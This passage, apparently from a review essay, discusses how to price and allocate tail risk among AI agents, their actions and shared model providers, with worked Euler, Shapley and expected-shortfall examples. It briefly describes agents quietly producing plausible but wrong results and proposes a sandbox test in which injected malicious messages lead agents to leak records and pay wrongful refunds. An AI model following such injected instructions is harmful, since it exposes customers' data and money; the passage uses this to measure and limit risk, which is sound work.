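Expected harm is also a weak basis for capital, because a certain loss of 1 million and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10 billion have the same R.

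The data requirements are heavy. To learn which component causes which behaviour, CENTRY uses records that each contain an observed interaction, the system's configuration and evidence about the cause, such as a controlled experiment, an audit or an incident investigation. Banerjee and Raju add a new case to the training examples only after later evidence supports the explanation. They also prove that the monitor can tell components apart only if each affects the system's behaviour in a distinguishable way. For example, a wrong answer caused by bad training data can look exactly like one caused by a bad model when seen from outside.

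### Charging an agent action by action

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) divides risk among an agent's actions. (A different Chen wrote *Explaining Risks*.) Only actions with outside effects count, such as paying an invoice or sending an e-mail. The contract names a safe default for each, such as saving the e-mail as a draft, and the charge is the risk if the agent acts minus the risk if it takes the default. If the risk is 2 under the default and 5 with a payment, the payment's charge is 3. This charge is a removal effect for one action, measured when the agent is about to take it.

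Charges add up within what Chen calls an underwriting boundary, for example all refunds by one company in one currency over a set period. Let E be the exposure accumulated so far and Φ(E) the risk at that exposure. The charge for an action that adds ΔE is Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E). Each action starts from the exposure at which the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel and the charges sum to Φ at the final exposure minus Φ at the initial exposure.

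The split still depends on the order. Suppose Φ(E) = E²/100 and an agent pays refunds of 10, 20 and 30, in thousands of euros.

| Refund | Charge, smallest first | Charge, largest first | Average over all orders | Stand-alone risk | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 20 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| 30 | 27 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Sum | 36 | 36 | 36 | 14 | 58 |

The first refund's charge is its stand-alone risk, and the last refund's charge is its removal effect. Splitting the refund of 30 into three refunds of 10 does not reduce the total charge, as Chen wants. But two identical refunds can have different charges because of their order, which violates symmetry. The average over all orders is the Shapley value, which here equals the Euler contributions divided by the degree of 2. None of these splits can keep every refund within its stand-alone risk, because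 those risks sum to only 14, less than the total risk.

The cancellation holds only if cumulative exposure captures everything relevant about past actions. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details and then pays the supplier creates a different risk from one that pays first, even though their cumulative exposure is the same. The boundary must also be hard to evade. If the operator divides the 60,000 euros equally between two companies with separate boundaries, the total charge falls from 36 to 9 + 9 = 18. One remedy Chen suggests is combining companies under common control.

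Two of Chen's other quantities, the charge for an action and the premium for a permission, do not add up to a total. Outside the boundary formula, an action that reduces risk has a charge of zero, so a step that adds 5 followed by one that removes 3 has a total charge of 5, although the risk is only 2. Capital for a set of permitted actions is the risk of the worst one, so a new permission can have a premium without raising the capital. For example, if an agent may already take an action with a risk of 8, permission for an irreversible action with a risk of 6 and a safe default of 1 has a premium of 5, but the capital stays at 8.

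Chen sets static Euler allocation aside as a standard tool that is "not new" and studies the price of a single action at the time of decision. For this purpose, expected shortfall has the defect that it can rank one loss as safer today even when it will rank the other as safer tomorrow whatever the news. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, and tomorrow's news will rule out either the first two or the last two. Loss X is 8, 8, 0 and 0 in the four outcomes, and loss Y is 9, 0, 1 and 0. Today, expected shortfall over the worst half is 8 for X and 5 for Y, so Y looks safer. Tomorrow, it will be 8 for X and 9 for Y if the first two outcomes remain, or 0 for X and 1 for Y if the last two remain.

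Chen avoids such reversals by working backwards from the final date and measuring, at each step, the risk of the next step's risk. Chen's reference choice is the exponential (entropic) risk measure introduced earlier, which is consistent over time but not homogeneous. Chen accepts Shapley-style alternatives and does not claim that the charges are the only valid split.

These charges work well for deciding whether to take one more action but poorly for comparing agents at the end of a year, because an agent that happened to act early is charged less when Φ is convex. They also require a simulator, a causal model or logs of past behaviour to estimate what would have happened under the safe default.

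*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses similar accounting for the steps of one task, which share a single budget for tail risk. The method estimates this risk by sampling possible costs and concentrating on the highest. Risky early steps leave less of the budget for later ones, so the order matters here too.

### Loss data and dependence on a few models

Insurers have little data to calibrate any of these schemes. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 90 per cent of their exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in policies that neither priced nor mentioned the risk. Developers keep detailed logs of failures but rarely share them, and public databases lack the detail needed for pricing. Some failures are hard to notice because an agent can keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

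The data also become outdated quickly. The report estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, a loss from two years ago involved agents whose longest tasks were one sixty-fourth as long as today's. The report's index of public incidents grew by roughly 100 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350 per cent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 per cent over the two years, although the report cautions that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. It also finds signs that the worst incidents are becoming more costly, which matters more for expected shortfall than the falling frequency does.

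Even the total risk may be undefined when several companies are involved. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that no EU instrument specifies how to combine risk assessments along a chain of agents from different providers.

Three providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments, so many agents can fail together. Nagaraj and Lee prove what this does to diversification. Suppose a shared fault has probability p and costs each agent M, and each agent also has independent losses that average μ. If p is at most 1 − τ, then as the fleet grows, expected shortfall per agent at confidence level τ approaches

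Mp/(1 − τ) + μ.

With M = 100,000 euros, p = 0.5 per cent, μ = 1,000 euros and a 99 per cent level, the limit is 51,000 euros per agent, however many agents the firm adds. Without the shared fault, it would be 1,000 euros. The Euler rule charges an agent in a large fleet the extra 50,000 euros only if the fault affects it, so moving one agent to an unaffected model cuts its charge to about 1,000 euros.

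Dividing the fleet between two providers may not lower the total. Suppose each provider has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a fault. Each fault then costs half as much as with a single provider, but the chance of at least one is almost twice as high. At the 99 per cent level, all faults are among the worst 1 per cent of cases, so the shared part of expected shortfall is still 50,000 euros per agent. At 99.5 per cent, it falls from 100,000 to about 50,000 euros. A firm that wants using a second provider to reduce its capital charges therefore has to choose a level at which expected shortfall falls.

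Losses can also spread between agents that react to one another. In an extension of the model, each agent's loss includes a fraction λ of the average loss of its peers, which multiplies the fleet's losses by 1/(1 − λ). Suppose λ = 0.5 and a fault directly costs half the agents 200 each and the rest nothing. The agents hit directly then lose 300 each and the others lose 100 each. A firm can charge agents for the losses they suffer, 300 and 100, or for the losses that start with them, 400 and 0. Both splits have the same total, but only the second correctly indicates which agents to move to another model.

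*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the danger is smaller because providers run several families of models with different weaknesses and most developers keep a backup with another provider. For now, insurers mainly limit their exposure by excluding large failures of upstream models and capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. The exclusion takes losses from a shared fault out of the insurer's total and leaves them with the firm that runs the agents.

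### The smallest useful test

No published study appears to have applied the Euler rule to the modules of a working AI system. *Explaining Risks* splits a model's risk among its input features. The nearest work on agents, *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), uses Shapley values to explain events such as market crashes in simulations run by language models.

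One attribution method treats every action by every agent as a player. It removes an action by replacing it with a safe one chosen by experts, then reruns the simulation with the remaining actions forced to repeat. Four agents and five time steps give 20 actions and more than a million combinations, but 1,000 random samples usually gave scores with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones. The method explains a single event after it has happened, whereas a capital charge would need an average over many bad runs and a comparison with the gradient.

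Three agents in a sandboxed company would be enough for that. One retrieves customer records, one sends e-mail, and one pays refunds. The experimenter can adjust each agent's limit on records retrieved, records sent or euros refunded. Some incoming messages contain malicious instructions. The loss in a run is the money wrongly refunded plus, say, 10 euros for each leaked record. Nagaraj and Lee object that no defensible exchange rate exists between exposed records and dollars, so the experimenter should repeat the calculation with other prices per record.

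The experimenter tests each agent separately against every attack and records how much it would retrieve, send or refund. The experimenter then trains a small ReLU network without biases on a separate set of attacks to predict the joint loss from these three figures. Using the sender's figure from the joint run would invalidate the test, because the sender can send only what the retrieving agent retrieved and would appear to cause the whole leak.

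The risk measure is expected shortfall over the worst 100 of 2,000 runs (5 per cent), and the gradient split averages gradient × input over those runs. The prediction error should count as a fourth part, so that the contributions sum to the expected shortfall of the real losses. With so few runs, the standard error of a share can be about 5 percentage points.

The same 2,000 attacks then have to run under twelve settings: all eight combinations of agents switched on or off, a 10 per cent cut in each of the three limits separately, and a 10 per cent cut in all three together. An agent that is switched off should take its safe default. The table shows the results, in units of 10,000 euros, if every bad run involves 2,000 records retrieved, a capacity to send 3,000, and 10,000 euros in refunds.

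| | Retrieving agent | Sending agent | Refund agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient split | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fall in risk after a 10 per cent cut | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Fall in risk when switched off | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If cutting one agent's limit by 10 per cent does not lower the risk by about a tenth of that agent's gradient contribution, the network has learned the losses but not their slopes, and its contributions are useless as signals. If cutting all three limits by 10 per cent does not lower the risk by about 10 per cent, the system itself is not homogeneous. This could happen because the agents rarely reach their limits, in which case the limits are the wrong measure of exposure. Retraining the network from several random starting points would show whether each agent's share is stable. Running all three agents on one base model, and then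 on two, would show how much of the tail risk comes from shared failures.
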